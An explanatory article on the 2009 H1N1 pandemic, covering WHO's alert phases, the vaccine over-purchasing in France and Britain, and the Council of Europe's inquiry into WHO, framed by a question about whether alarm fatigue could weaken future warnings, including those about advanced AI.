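# Alarm fatigue after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and whether warnings about advanced AI could meet the same backlash

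## What happened in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic?

A new influenza virus caused the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. People called it swine flu because its genes came from viruses that circulate in pigs. Doctors first noticed it in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009 and ended the declaration on 10 August 2010. By then more than 214 countries and territories had reported cases, and laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, a count that excludes people who died untested. Most patients had a mild illness and recovered within a week.

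Governments had prepared for a much worse pandemic. In 2010, parliamentarians and journalists accused health authorities of exaggerating the threat, wasting money and being too close to drug companies. A backlash like this could weaken the next warning, whether it is about another virus or about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of human experts, including AI research.

### Why governments expected a severe pandemic

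An influenza pandemic begins when a flu virus to which most people have no immunity starts to spread easily between humans. Of the three in the twentieth century, the pandemic of 1918–19 killed an estimated 20 to 50 million people, and those of 1957 and 1968 killed between one and four million each. *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside committee's review of WHO's conduct in 2009, traced most of the previous decade's pandemic planning to a single threat, the H5N1 strain of bird flu.

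H5N1 first jumped from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997, when it infected 18 and killed six. It returned in late 2003 and spread among millions of wild and domestic birds. By early 2011 WHO had counted about 500 confirmed human cases, and about 60% of those patients had died. Nearly all had caught the virus from birds. The fear was that it would start spreading between people and stay anywhere near as lethal. SARS, another new respiratory disease, added to the worry in 2003. It killed 774 people, and air travellers carried it between continents within weeks.

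Pandemic planners who focused on H5N1 expected very many deaths, because that virus was so lethal. They also thought health workers might be able to stop an outbreak at its source with antiviral drugs and quarantine, because H5N1 spread so poorly from person to person. Neither assumption held in 2009. The H1N1 virus reached several countries within days, and the great majority of the people it infected never needed hospital care.

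By the time the H1N1 virus appeared, 74% of countries had a pandemic plan. In the United States, state health departments had received $550 million for pandemic preparation, and the federal government had begun buying enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013, *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). Britain had large drug stockpiles and plans to buy up to 132 million doses of vaccine, enough for everyone in the country. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, the independent review commissioned by British ministers, Hine (2010) judged those preparations sound value for money but acknowledged that the virus was milder than the bird flu Britain had planned for.

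Vaccine was harder to prepare in advance than drugs, because manufacturers can match a vaccine to a pandemic virus only after the virus appears. Governments that waited until then to order would join a queue, so many signed advance purchase contracts. *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) explains that under these contracts the buyer commits to a product that does not exist yet, often at a fixed volume and price, and must pay even if the need has passed by the time it arrives. The manufacturer sets capacity aside in return for a guaranteed market, while the buyer gets a place at the front of the queue but takes on the risk of buying too much. Sixteen European Union countries had such a contract in place for H1N1. Critics later called them "sleeping contracts" because some took effect only when WHO declared a pandemic.

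American officials also remembered a vaccination campaign that had gone wrong. In February 1976 laboratories found a swine-type H1N1 virus, similar to that of 1918, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It had infected more than 200 soldiers and killed one. In a memo, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) proposed vaccinating the whole population, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed. The campaign immunised some 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). The virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors reported an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among the vaccinated, and officials halted the programme on 16 December.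 Iskander and colleagues note that later research confirmed the link. Within days of the halt, a *New York Times* article called the affair a fiasco, and in February 1977 a new health secretary dismissed the CDC's director. That director was Sencer, so he had a personal stake in the conclusion he and Millar reached, that health officials should err on the side of overreaction.

### What WHO can and cannot do

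WHO answers to its member states, which numbered 193 in 2009. Their delegates meet once a year as the World Health Assembly to set policy and approve the budget. They also elect the director-general, who was then Margaret Chan. The agency can advise governments, send experts and ship drugs from its own stocks, but it cannot make a government do anything.

Its main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 194 countries. The version in force in 2009 dated from 2005 and had taken effect in June 2007. The older rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new ones cover any event that might threaten health across borders, including chemical and radiological accidents, and they work in steps:

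- Each country keeps up a system for detecting outbreaks and runs an office, reachable at all hours, that deals with WHO.
- When something unusual turns up, officials put it through a decision chart in the treaty. If it might amount to an international emergency, they must notify WHO.
- The director-general convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts and hears its advice.
- She alone then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which the treaty defines as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.
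- After consulting the committee again, she can issue temporary recommendations, for instance on travel. A country that imposes stricter measures must give WHO its scientific reasons.

A country that ignores the last point faces no penalty. The WHO review called the lack of enforceable sanctions the treaty's most important structural weakness. For example, WHO advised against restricting trade throughout the emergency, but several countries still banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, even though international agencies had assured them that pork did not carry the infection. The effect of a declaration therefore depends mostly on what others have already decided to do when one is made.

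### The pandemic phases

Besides the emergency declaration, WHO used a six-phase pandemic alert scale. The scale came from WHO's influenza planning guidance, not the treaty, but in 2009 the same Emergency Committee advised on both the declaration and the scale. WHO had just finished revising the guidance when the outbreak began, and posted the new version on 25 April 2009. It listed the phases as follows.

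| Phase | What had to be happening | What the guidance called for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A flu virus circulates in animals; in phase 2 it has also infected people | Write and rehearse national plans |
| 3 | Scattered human cases or small clusters, without enough person-to-person spread to sustain outbreaks in a community | The same |
| 4 | Verified person-to-person spread that can sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain the virus at its source; other countries get ready |
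| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their plans; the rest prepare for imminent spread |
| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another WHO region | The same as phase 5 |

The table doesn't include severity, so a virus that caused only mild illness would have reached phase 6 if it had spread far enough. Officials tried to explain this. UN News' *Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic* (2009) quotes the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, describing the move to phase 6 as "a formal statement about the geographic spread of disease" that should not alarm anyone on its own. But another page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and the agency's quiet rewording of its online texts was central to a later dispute over whether it had changed the definition.

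On paper, the step from phase 5 to phase 6 did not change what a country should do. It mattered because governments and manufacturers had made their own plans and contracts depend on the declaration of a pandemic. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a critical report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a 47-country human rights body), Flynn (2010) describes phase 6 as the event that triggered national vaccination strategies and activated dormant contracts. Flynn quotes Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, as saying that phase 6 was meant to make governments start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". India's national plan also tied stronger surveillance, laboratory support and airport screening to phases 5 and 6, according to *Public Health Policy and Experience of the 2009 H1N1 Influenza Pandemic*.

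Still, WHO and Britain took major steps before 11 June. WHO began shipping three million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir to 72 countries as soon as it declared phase 5. Britain announced on 29 April that it would raise its antiviral stockpile from 33.5 million to 50 million courses, and by mid-May it had agreements for up to 90 million doses of vaccine.

### Timeline

The earliest cases occurred in Mexico in February and March 2009, and doctors there took them for late seasonal flu. *Early Outbreak of 2009 Influenza A (H1N1) in Mexico* cites an estimate that the first case in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in Veracruz, occurred on 15 February. By 6 April health workers there had counted 444 cases of respiratory illness among about 2,600 residents. On 12 April, Mexico confirmed the outbreak in reply to a query from WHO's regional office and reported that it might be an international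 emergency.

At about the same time, the CDC was examining samples from two children in southern California who had fallen ill in late March and recovered. Both had a flu virus that nobody had seen before in humans or animals. The United States notified WHO on 18 April, according to *Global health security and the International Health Regulations*. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical. This made the virus look more dangerous, because Mexico by then had nearly 1,000 suspected cases and 59 deaths, and some of the severely ill were young and previously healthy. Hardly any of those cases had a laboratory result, so nobody could tell how many mild infections there were for each death.

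The Emergency Committee first met on 25 April, by teleconference. It advised that the outbreak was an international emergency but that the alert should stay at phase 3 until more was known. Chan declared the emergency that day, the first under the revised treaty. Two days later, with confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and Britain, she moved to phase 4. The committee had already concluded that the virus had spread too far to contain. Chan (2009) said in *Statement by WHO Director-General, Dr Margaret Chan* that the higher phase meant a pandemic was more likely, but not inevitable. WHO dates the move to phase 5 to 29 April (28 April in the British review), when there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. Chan consulted only three officers of the Emergency Committee before that move, a shortcut that the review committee later criticised.

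On 11 May WHO posted an assessment saying that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people, though the severe cases were strikingly young. WHO did not move to phase 6 until a month later, on 11 June, when there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. The committee was unanimous, and the deciding evidence was that the virus was spreading within communities far from North America. *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, lists Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom. Chan told reporters that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients were recovering without treatment.

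Over the following months, the new virus dominated the southern hemisphere's winter flu season, and by September flu activity in the United States was higher than usual for the time of year. Britain had recorded 60 deaths by 21 August. During the autumn wave the total rose to 137 by 29 October and 283 by 10 December, and it reached 457 by the following March.

Governments ordered vaccine quickly, but the first doses took about five months, partly because the vaccine strains grew poorly in the chicken eggs that manufacturers use. Britain began vaccinating front-line health workers and patients at high risk on 21 October, and added children under five on 19 November. By the time vaccine was plentiful, public interest had faded in some countries. Trials had also shown that one dose was usually enough, though planners had counted on two. Some governments were left with large surpluses, whose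 cost caused a scandal, while many poorer countries had little or no vaccine. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries.

The Emergency Committee met for the last time on 10 August 2010 and advised that the virus was settling into the pattern of seasonal flu. Chan ended both the emergency and phase 6 the same day. She attributed the outcome partly to preparation and partly to "pure good luck", in that the virus had not mutated into a deadlier form and resistance to oseltamivir had not become widespread.

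### False alarm, alarm fatigue and chilling effect

A *false alarm* is a warning after which the harm does not occur, even if the warning was reasonable at the time. The 1976 warning was clearly a false alarm, since no pandemic came. The 2009 warning is harder to classify, because the worldwide spread that WHO warned of did happen, but the severe pandemic described in the plans did not. A citizen who heard "pandemic" and thought of 1918 had some reason to feel misled, and much more reason than an official who knew the phase definitions.

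*Alarm fatigue*, or the cry-wolf effect, occurs when people respond less to new warnings because earlier ones were not followed by the expected harm. For example, a nurse might skip the next pandemic vaccine because the last pandemic did less harm than expected.

The *chilling effect* makes people reluctant to warn of a danger or prepare for it because they fear being blamed for overreacting. An adviser can be fully convinced of a danger and still keep quiet for fear of being dismissed, as Sencer was in 1977. Flynn observes that under uncertainty, policy-makers may choose whatever shields them from accusations instead of the best solution. Flynn had overreaction in mind, and in 2009 this motive could have led policy-makers to buy too much vaccine. After a public scandal about buying too much, the same motive favours doing less.

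Alarm fatigue and a chilling effect both leave a country underprepared, so they are easy to confuse from outside. A health minister might let a stockpile expire because she no longer believes the forecasts, which is alarm fatigue, or because she believes them but fears headlines about waste, which is a chilling effect. More persuasive forecasts would not help in the second case. Fatigue should show up as people responding less to warnings of the same strength, while a chilling effect should show up as warnings that come later or sound weaker than the facts justify.

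People can lose trust after a false alarm for reasons other than fatigue. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modelling study, attributes a lasting effect on people's willingness to seek vaccines and a loss of confidence in official decisions to the 1976 campaign. But Americans learned that winter both that the pandemic had not come and that the vaccine had harmed some of the people who took it. Someone who refused the next vaccine because of that harm was not showing alarm fatigue.

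## Why did vaccine purchases become a scandal?

By spring 2010, France, Britain and several other European countries owned millions of doses of H1N1 vaccine that hardly anyone wanted. They had planned on two doses per person, but trials then showed that one was usually enough, and most people did not get vaccinated at all.

The French case is the best documented. Flynn used it to show how much public money was wasted on the pandemic. The Court of Auditors, which checks French public spending, reconstructed the vaccine purchase almost day by day in a study that Milon (2011) presented to the French Senate in *Rapport d'information*.

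### How France came to order 94 million doses

France signed advance purchase contracts with the drug companies Sanofi Pasteur and Novartis in 2005, during the bird flu scare. In 2009 neither company had the capacity to supply the quantities France had counted on, so the government turned to GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which already had a contract with Britain.

In early May, GSK offered to reserve 50 million doses if France answered by 12 May. The government's influenza committee met by telephone on Sunday 10 May. It had no time for a new analysis, so it repeated its 2008 advice on H5N1, which was to have vaccine for everybody. Three days later the committee withdrew this advice, calling it a temporary opinion given under pressure, and offered to write a new one. Nobody asked for a new opinion, and the government accepted GSK's offer on 14 May. The committee's chairman later told a parliamentary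 inquiry that he thought they could have waited a little.

Only afterwards did officials work out how much vaccine France needed:

- Two doses for each of 65 million people made 130 million. The two-dose rule came from work on H5N1 vaccines, since nobody had yet tested a vaccine against the new virus.
- People over 65 had often met related viruses earlier in life, so officials allowed them one dose each. That brought the total down to 119 million.
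- Officials expected a quarter of the population to refuse, which left about 90 million.

The last assumption was the most damaging. Officials based it partly on a local meningitis campaign, in which 15% of parents had refused vaccination for their children, and on the 10% of parents who turn down the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. They estimated how many people would refuse a vaccine even against a grave danger, but left out people who might decline because this flu seemed mild. In early July the prime minister approved firm orders for 94 million doses from four companies.

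By then officials also had good reason to think the vaccine would come too late to stop the epidemic. The director-general of health wrote on 17 June that it would probably arrive in the middle of the wave. On 26 June France's High Council for Public Health advised that a campaign starting more than 30 days after the virus began to circulate would do very little to slow it. A late campaign could still protect the people who were vaccinated, but it could not do much to protect others, and protecting others had been the main medical argument for vaccinating nearly the whole country.

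The Court concluded that the decision to buy vaccine for everyone was political and ethical. Ministers did not want to turn anyone away if the virus became deadlier. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, wrote to the prime minister on 3 July that people might blame the government in the autumn for spending heavily on useless vaccine. She thought this risk was far less serious than the responsibility the government would bear if it failed to prepare for a deadlier epidemic.

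### One dose, and few takers

The European medicines regulator formally endorsed a single dose on 20 November 2009, although this had looked very likely for more than a month. France did not move to stop deliveries until early January. The health ministry said it had wanted to be ready for a second wave and to have enough vaccine in single-dose packs. The Court was not persuaded, and thought France should have cancelled 65 million doses instead of 50 million and that this would still have left a comfortable margin.

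Officials had set up special vaccination centres that could handle 75% of the population, but only about a tenth of that number came. Polls had shown interest falling since late summer, while rumours about the vaccines' safety spread online. Family doctors, whom many patients would have asked for advice, could not give the vaccine in their own surgeries until 12 January, when the epidemic was over. The only rush came in late November and early December, when long queues formed in the big cities. It was brief, but the government took it as proof that its strategy was right.

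If officials had planned for one dose per person and kept their assumption about refusals, they would have ordered about 49 million doses. Planning for a second dose therefore accounts for about 45 million of the 94 million ordered, and overestimating demand accounts for most of the rest. Nobody could have known in July how the dose trials would turn out, but it was easier to foresee that fewer people would get vaccinated against a mild flu than against meningitis.

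### The French bill

Flynn's figures date from June 2010, and the later audit mostly confirms them.

| | Flynn | Milon |
|---|---|---|
| Doses ordered | 94 million | 94 million |
| Doses cancelled | 50 million | 50 million |
| People vaccinated | 5.7 million by March 2010 | 5.4 million (8.5% of the population) |
| Cost of vaccine | €365 million | €383 million, including €48.5 million in compensation to manufacturers |
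| Doses left over | 25 million | 18.3 million in October 2010, 9.8 million that December |

France ended up buying 44 million doses, but health workers used only 5.9 million to vaccinate people. About 2.7 million more were wasted, largely because most of the vaccine came in multi-dose vials and too few patients turned up to finish them. The stock also shrank because France gave 12 million doses to WHO and destroyed more than 10 million that had expired.

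Vaccine made up only about half the cost. The Court put the whole campaign at €700–760 million, or roughly €130–140 per person vaccinated. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes* reports that the Court's annual report gave a lower total of €662.6 million, still well above the €510 million Bachelot had told parliament. Both the €662.6 million and the €510 million were less than half of the €1.5 billion the government had expected to spend in autumn 2009.

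French administrative law allows the state to end a contract on its own authority if it pays compensation. France paid about €1 for each dose it cancelled, compared with about €7.60 for each dose it kept.

### Britain's contracts

Britain was better placed at the start because it had signed advance purchase contracts with GSK and Baxter in July 2007. These let it buy from 30 million to 132 million doses once WHO declared phase 6. But the contracts were flexible only until Britain placed its order, because they had no break clause that would let it cancel later deliveries. Baxter agreed to add one in 2009, but GSK refused.

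Ministers made the main decision on 11 May, five weeks before the first British death, agreeing to buy enough early vaccine for 45% of the population, with the option of covering the rest if WHO declared a pandemic. Three days later the health secretary, Alan Johnson, told parliament that the government intended to get enough for everyone, and ministers confirmed this on 17 June. When both manufacturers had trouble growing the virus, the government bought another 30 million doses from GSK as insurance, bringing its GSK order to 90 million.

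Britain turned out not to need most of the vaccine it had ordered as insurance. In April 2010, GSK agreed to let it take just under 35 million doses, less than half the order, even though the contract had no break clause. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reports that England had by then given about 4.9 million doses to people in priority groups and still held just over 20 million. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much a break clause would have saved, because the contract terms were confidential.

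The British and French purchases give limited support to the common criticism that "sleeping contracts" caused the waste by forcing governments to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration, known as phase 6, did activate Britain's contracts, but ministers chose to buy enough for the whole population when they could have bought less than a quarter as much. France made its deal with GSK, for more than half of the vaccine France eventually ordered, four weeks before the declaration.

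### Were 65,000 British deaths a forecast?

In July 2009 the British government published a figure of 65,000 possible deaths. Hine describes it as a "reasonable worst-case" planning assumption, meant to show hospitals and local services how bad a situation they should be able to handle. Flynn wrongly writes that the Department of Health announced that this many deaths "were to be expected".

The estimate came from published assumptions that 30% of the population would fall ill and that between 0.1% and 0.35% of those patients would die. In a population of 61 million, that means between about 18,000 and 64,000 deaths. By early September officials had dropped the higher death rate. The recorded total by March 2010 was 457 deaths.

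Still, people had understandable reasons to take 65,000 as a prediction. England's chief medical officer carefully explained to journalists how a reasonable worst case differs from a prediction, and some reported it properly, but the word "reasonable" suggests something fairly likely. Hine found that each input was a reasonable worst case on its own, but that combining them produced an increasingly unlikely scenario. Once the first wave had provided enough data, the government's modellers forecast the second wave very accurately, but the government kept using the planning assumptions in public.

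French planners produced a similar range of 16,000 to 40,000 deaths. They assumed that 8 to 20 million people would catch the virus and that two in every thousand of them would die. The Court could not find the source of the assumed death rate. France eventually attributed 342 deaths to the virus.

### Poland's refusal

Poland was one of the few European countries that did not buy large quantities of vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, explained why at a hearing of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in March 2010. Her advisers had identified 2 million people at high risk, and the government had set money aside to vaccinate them. But the manufacturers would sell only to the government, wanted it to take full responsibility for side effects, and asked two to three times the price of seasonal flu vaccine. Kopacz, a doctor, said she would not become a hostage to private interests.

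France accepted fairly similar terms. According to Milon, the state guaranteed every supplier against liability, except where the company itself was at fault. The average French price, €7.60 including tax, was a little under twice the factory price of seasonal vaccine. The Court saw no clear sign that manufacturers had used the emergency to raise prices, but it could not really judge without their cost data.

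Flynn's account of Poland's refusal emphasises worries about safety and distrust of the companies, while the Court says the countries that stayed out did so mainly for financial reasons. The refusal saved Poland a good deal of money and embarrassment, but it also left 2 million vulnerable people without the vaccine their government had planned to give them. Kopacz would have had a much harder time at that hearing if the virus had become more dangerous over the winter.

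### Too late in America, too much in Europe

In the United States, the first complaint was about shortage. When infections peaked in October 2009, deliveries were far behind what officials had led people to expect, and patients queued at clinics that soon ran out of vaccine. The country had ordered 251 million doses but had vaccinated only about 61 million people by the end of the year, so it too ended up with a surplus, and within a few months the purchase could look extravagant.

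French officials compiled the following comparison for the parliamentary inquiries. Its figures are early counts and slightly overstate the share of people vaccinated, because some people had two doses. The vaccine totals are for doses ordered, not doses finally accepted.

| Country | Doses ordered (millions) | People vaccinated by end of 2009 (millions) | Share of population | Doses ordered per person vaccinated |
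|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 18 | 6 | 65% | 3 |
| Canada | 51 | 15 | 44% | 3 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 5.4 | 32% | 6 |
| United States | 251 | 61 | 20% | 4 |
| Germany | 50 | 8 | 10% | 6 |
| France | 94 | 6 | 9% | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 130 | 5 | 8% | 26 |
| Belgium | 12.6 | 0.7 | 7% | 18 |
| Spain | 37 | 2 | 4% | 19 |
| Italy | 24 | 2.4 | 4% | 10 |

Sweden and Britain each ordered about two doses per inhabitant, but Sweden vaccinated a share of its population eight times as large as Britain's. A large order therefore did not have to end in a large surplus. A modest order, like Italy's, could still leave most of the vaccine unused.

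### What the national inquiries found

Hine called the British response "proportionate and effective" and regarded advance purchase contracts as a valuable tool, provided that future ones let the government adjust the quantity. She was more critical of how ministers make decisions. When information is scarce, she wrote, governments tend to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. They could instead plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She did not say which approach was better, only that ministers should choose between them deliberately.

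The French inquiries were harsher. A Senate committee examined the role of drug companies, including experts' ties to them, and concluded that the manufacturers had more or less dictated the contracts. It found nearly identical terms in every foreign contract it could learn about except Spain's. The committee and the Court objected that the health ministry had used an exemption meant for defence purchases to avoid competitive bidding for the GSK and Baxter contracts. The exemption also helped keep the terms secret until France's freedom-of-information commission forced their release.

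The Court and Milon disagreed about why France had bargained so badly. The Court blamed the size of the order, because only a few companies could supply that much vaccine and France had to take what they offered. In the Court's view, France could have put a smaller order for people at risk out to competition. Milon doubted this explanation, because Baxter's French contract covered just 4 million doses and was equally one-sided. Countries with small orders also had to accept the same conditions. But the Court found no written evidence that French negotiators had seriously asked for the right to reduce their order, and Baxter confirmed that its contracts with some other countries tied the quantity to how severe the pandemic became. Together with Spain's better terms, this suggests that France had at least some room to negotiate.

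The lower house of the French parliament, the Assemblée nationale, held its own inquiry into the vaccination campaign. Its chairman, Jean-Christophe Lagarde, complained that WHO had refused to testify. Much of what is known about the rushed advice of May 2009 comes from the inquiry's hearings. The director-general of health told the inquiry that France had to be able to offer everyone the vaccine because many severe cases could suddenly make people want it.

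Manufacturers defended the contracts in the UK Vaccine Industry Group's *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review*, arguing that signing in advance had allowed companies to invest in production and had spared everyone complex negotiations during an emergency. France had no usable contract and had to decide on 50 million doses within days, which supports the second point.

### Sales or profit?

Flynn cites an estimate by the investment bank JP Morgan that sales of H1N1 vaccine in 2009 would bring manufacturers "overall profits" of $7–10 billion. This figure came up repeatedly in the argument over who had gained from the pandemic.

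This was almost certainly the value of the sales, not the profit. The ten countries in the table above and four others in the same French comparison together ordered just under 800 million doses. If every dose had arrived, they would have paid about €6 billion at the average French price, or a little over $8 billion at the time. That is already in the middle of the bank's range. The companies could have made that much profit from these orders only if the vaccine had cost almost nothing to produce. They probably received less from these countries, because France, Britain and others cancelled so much of what they had ordered.

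Flynn also mentions that Sanofi-Aventis, the parent company of Sanofi Pasteur, made a net profit of €7.8 billion in a record year for flu vaccine. That figure covers the entire group, which sold many other medicines, and is more than all fourteen countries together would have paid every H1N1 vaccine supplier.

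## What did the Council of Europe accuse WHO of, and how did WHO answer?

Some European parliamentarians suspected that the vaccine makers, who profited from the pandemic, had also helped to bring about WHO's declaration of it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members also sit in their national parliaments, investigated this suspicion from December 2009 to June 2010. Its inquiry began with an accusation of corruption and ended with a resolution that mostly criticised WHO's secrecy.

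### From "Faked Pandemics" to Resolution 1749

In October 2009, the journal *Science* reported allegations in the Netherlands that Albert Osterhaus, a prominent Dutch virologist, had stoked fear of the pandemic to help his business interests in vaccines. *The “Fake Pandemic” Charge Goes Mainstream and WHO’s Credibility Nosedives* (Sandman and Lanard, 2010) traces the dispute from those allegations onward. Sandman and Lanard are risk communication consultants, and both had worked for WHO.

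On 18 December, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and outgoing member of the Assembly, took the charge further in a motion titled *Faked Pandemics* (Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues, 2009). It asserted that drug companies had influenced scientists and health agencies "to alarm governments worldwide" so that the companies could sell patented drugs and vaccines. It also asserted that governments had squandered health budgets as a result and exposed millions of healthy people to poorly tested vaccines. The motion is three short paragraphs long and cites no evidence. Fourteen members signed it, including Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP. The Assembly's health committee then chose Flynn to investigate the charge he had signed and write its report.

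The first hearing took place on 26 January 2010. According to Croakey's *WHO defends itself against faked pandemic claims*, its public title was "Faked pandemics: a threat to public health". Wodarg argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold. Professor Keil, an epidemiologist from the University of Münster, objected to comparisons with 1918, when undernourished soldiers spread the infection and doctors had no penicillin. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's special adviser on pandemic influenza, replied that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little.

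At the second hearing, in Paris on 29 March, Tom Jefferson of the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, said that only 7% to 15% of people with flu symptoms have influenza. If so, flu vaccine could not prevent most of the illnesses that vaccination campaigns were aimed at. WHO responded in writing when Flynn visited its headquarters in April. It said that the share varied by season and place, and that in some places up to 70% of patients with flu symptoms had the pandemic virus.

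Flynn's committee adopted his report on 4 June. That day he held a press conference with Fiona Godlee, editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, which had just published its own investigation of WHO's advisers. The full Assembly debated the report on 24 June. Mara (2010), in *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*, reports that 60 members voted for the resolution, one voted against and one abstained. The Assembly had 318 seats, so most members did not take part in the vote.

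The resolution was much milder than the motion. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), also known as Resolution 1749, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe expressed alarm at wasted money and unjustified fear, but it did not call the pandemic fake and wrote only of "concerns about the possible influence of the pharmaceutical industry". It regretted that WHO had kept its advisers' names secret, had been slow to revise its view of the danger, and had become "highly defensive". It asked health authorities to publish every adviser's interests and to keep anyone with a conflict of interest out of sensitive decisions. It also suggested a public fund for independent research, perhaps paid for by a compulsory levy on drug companies.

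None of this was binding, because the Assembly can only call on governments and institutions to act. Flynn could invite witnesses and send questions, but he could not make WHO hand over documents, and WHO never gave him the names he wanted. During the June debate, one British member complained that WHO had not even turned up. WHO does not answer to the Council of Europe, so the Assembly's best route to it was through the Council's member states, nearly all of which also belonged to WHO. The Assembly urged them to use their influence there. In a companion text, Recommendation 1929, it also asked the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, to start work on a code of good governance for health.

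### Did WHO change the definition of a pandemic?

WHO made two separate changes in the spring of 2009, which Flynn's report treats as one. It posted a new edition of its influenza guidance on 25 April. It also changed a web page called "Pandemic Preparedness", which had been online since at least February 2003. When a CNN reporter asked about that page's grim wording in early May, WHO took the page down immediately and later put up a different text. A spokeswoman, Natalie Boudou, said the old wording had been a mistake and apologised for the confusion.

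| | Web page before May 2009 | Web page after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new flu virus appears to which people have no immunity | The same, but a pandemic "may occur" |
| Harm | Epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness" | Pandemics "can be either mild or severe in the illness and death they cause" |
| Change over time | Nothing | Severity "can change over the course of that pandemic" |

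Comparing the two texts shows why critics thought WHO had changed its definition. In a statement of 10 June 2010, quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening*, WHO replied that the old wording "was never a formal definition" and reflected what might happen if H5N1 began to spread easily among people. On this view, the old wording only described pandemics, and the conditions for declaring one were in the phases of the official guidance.

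The distinction is real, but a reader of the website could hardly have guessed it, because the sentence began "An influenza pandemic occurs when", as definitions usually do. Another WHO spokesman, Gregory Hartl, conceded in June 2010 that people could take the sentence for a definition and that WHO was at fault for the confusion.

The guidance matters more, because WHO used it to decide when to declare a pandemic. It went through three editions.

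| Edition | What WHO required before declaring a pandemic | Role of severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Several outbreaks in at least one country, and spread to others | Signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population |
| 2005 | Increased and sustained spread in the general population | One of several factors that officials might consider when telling phases 3, 4 and 5 apart |
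| 2009 | Sustained community outbreaks in more than one WHO region (phase 6) | None |

WHO told Flynn that severity had never been a requirement. This is true of the 2005 edition but hard to reconcile with the 1999 edition, which WHO quoted in the same answer. WHO could fairly have said that severity was part of the test in 1999 and an optional consideration in 2005, and that it then dropped severity because nobody can measure it early in a pandemic.

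It is much harder to argue that WHO changed the rules so that H1N1 would qualify. In a letter to the BMJ, Chan pointed out that her staff had finished the new edition in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the virus. *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) reproduces the letter. The 2005 edition would not have stopped her from declaring a pandemic either. Sandman and Lanard think she might have done so sooner under the old rules, because the new ones made WHO wait for the virus to spread widely outside the Americas. Even the 1999 test would probably have allowed a declaration, since the virus was killing some young and previously healthy people.

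Flynn himself reports that China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other countries urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic. He took this as a sign that governments disliked the new criteria. It also means that governments were pressing WHO to delay the declaration, and WHO did wait.

### The secret Emergency Committee

The Emergency Committee advised Chan on whether to declare a pandemic, and she would not say who was on it. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, put the membership at 16. WHO had named only the chairman, John MacKenzie. The reporters emailed roughly 15 flu specialists on the roster from which WHO chose the committee. Members had signed confidentiality agreements that barred them from saying they belonged, but Cohen and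 Carter confirmed three names: Arnold Monto, John Wood and Masato Tashiro.

WHO said it kept the members' names secret to protect them from commercial and political pressure. It normally names its advisers once their work is over, which for most panels means after a single meeting, but this committee served for more than a year. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that MacKenzie defended the secrecy before WHO's own review panel in April 2010. He said that companies could have approached only him, because they knew only his name, and that none had.

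This answers only part of the complaint. Keeping the names secret might stop a company from lobbying a member during the pandemic, but it doesn't address ties the member already had, and it keeps outsiders from checking for them. Monto, for example, received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GSK in the last three quarters of 2009. Wood and Tashiro had no personal conflicts of interest, although Wood's institute worked closely with manufacturers because it tested their vaccines.

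WHO was also inconsistent about secrecy, since it did publish the names and interests of its standing vaccine advisers, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts, who dealt with the same companies. David Salisbury, who chaired that group, told the BMJ that journalists had abused its members over decisions they had no part in, because theirs were the only names available. He thought secrecy made sense for advice on bioterrorism, where publicity could put people in danger, but not for pandemic flu.

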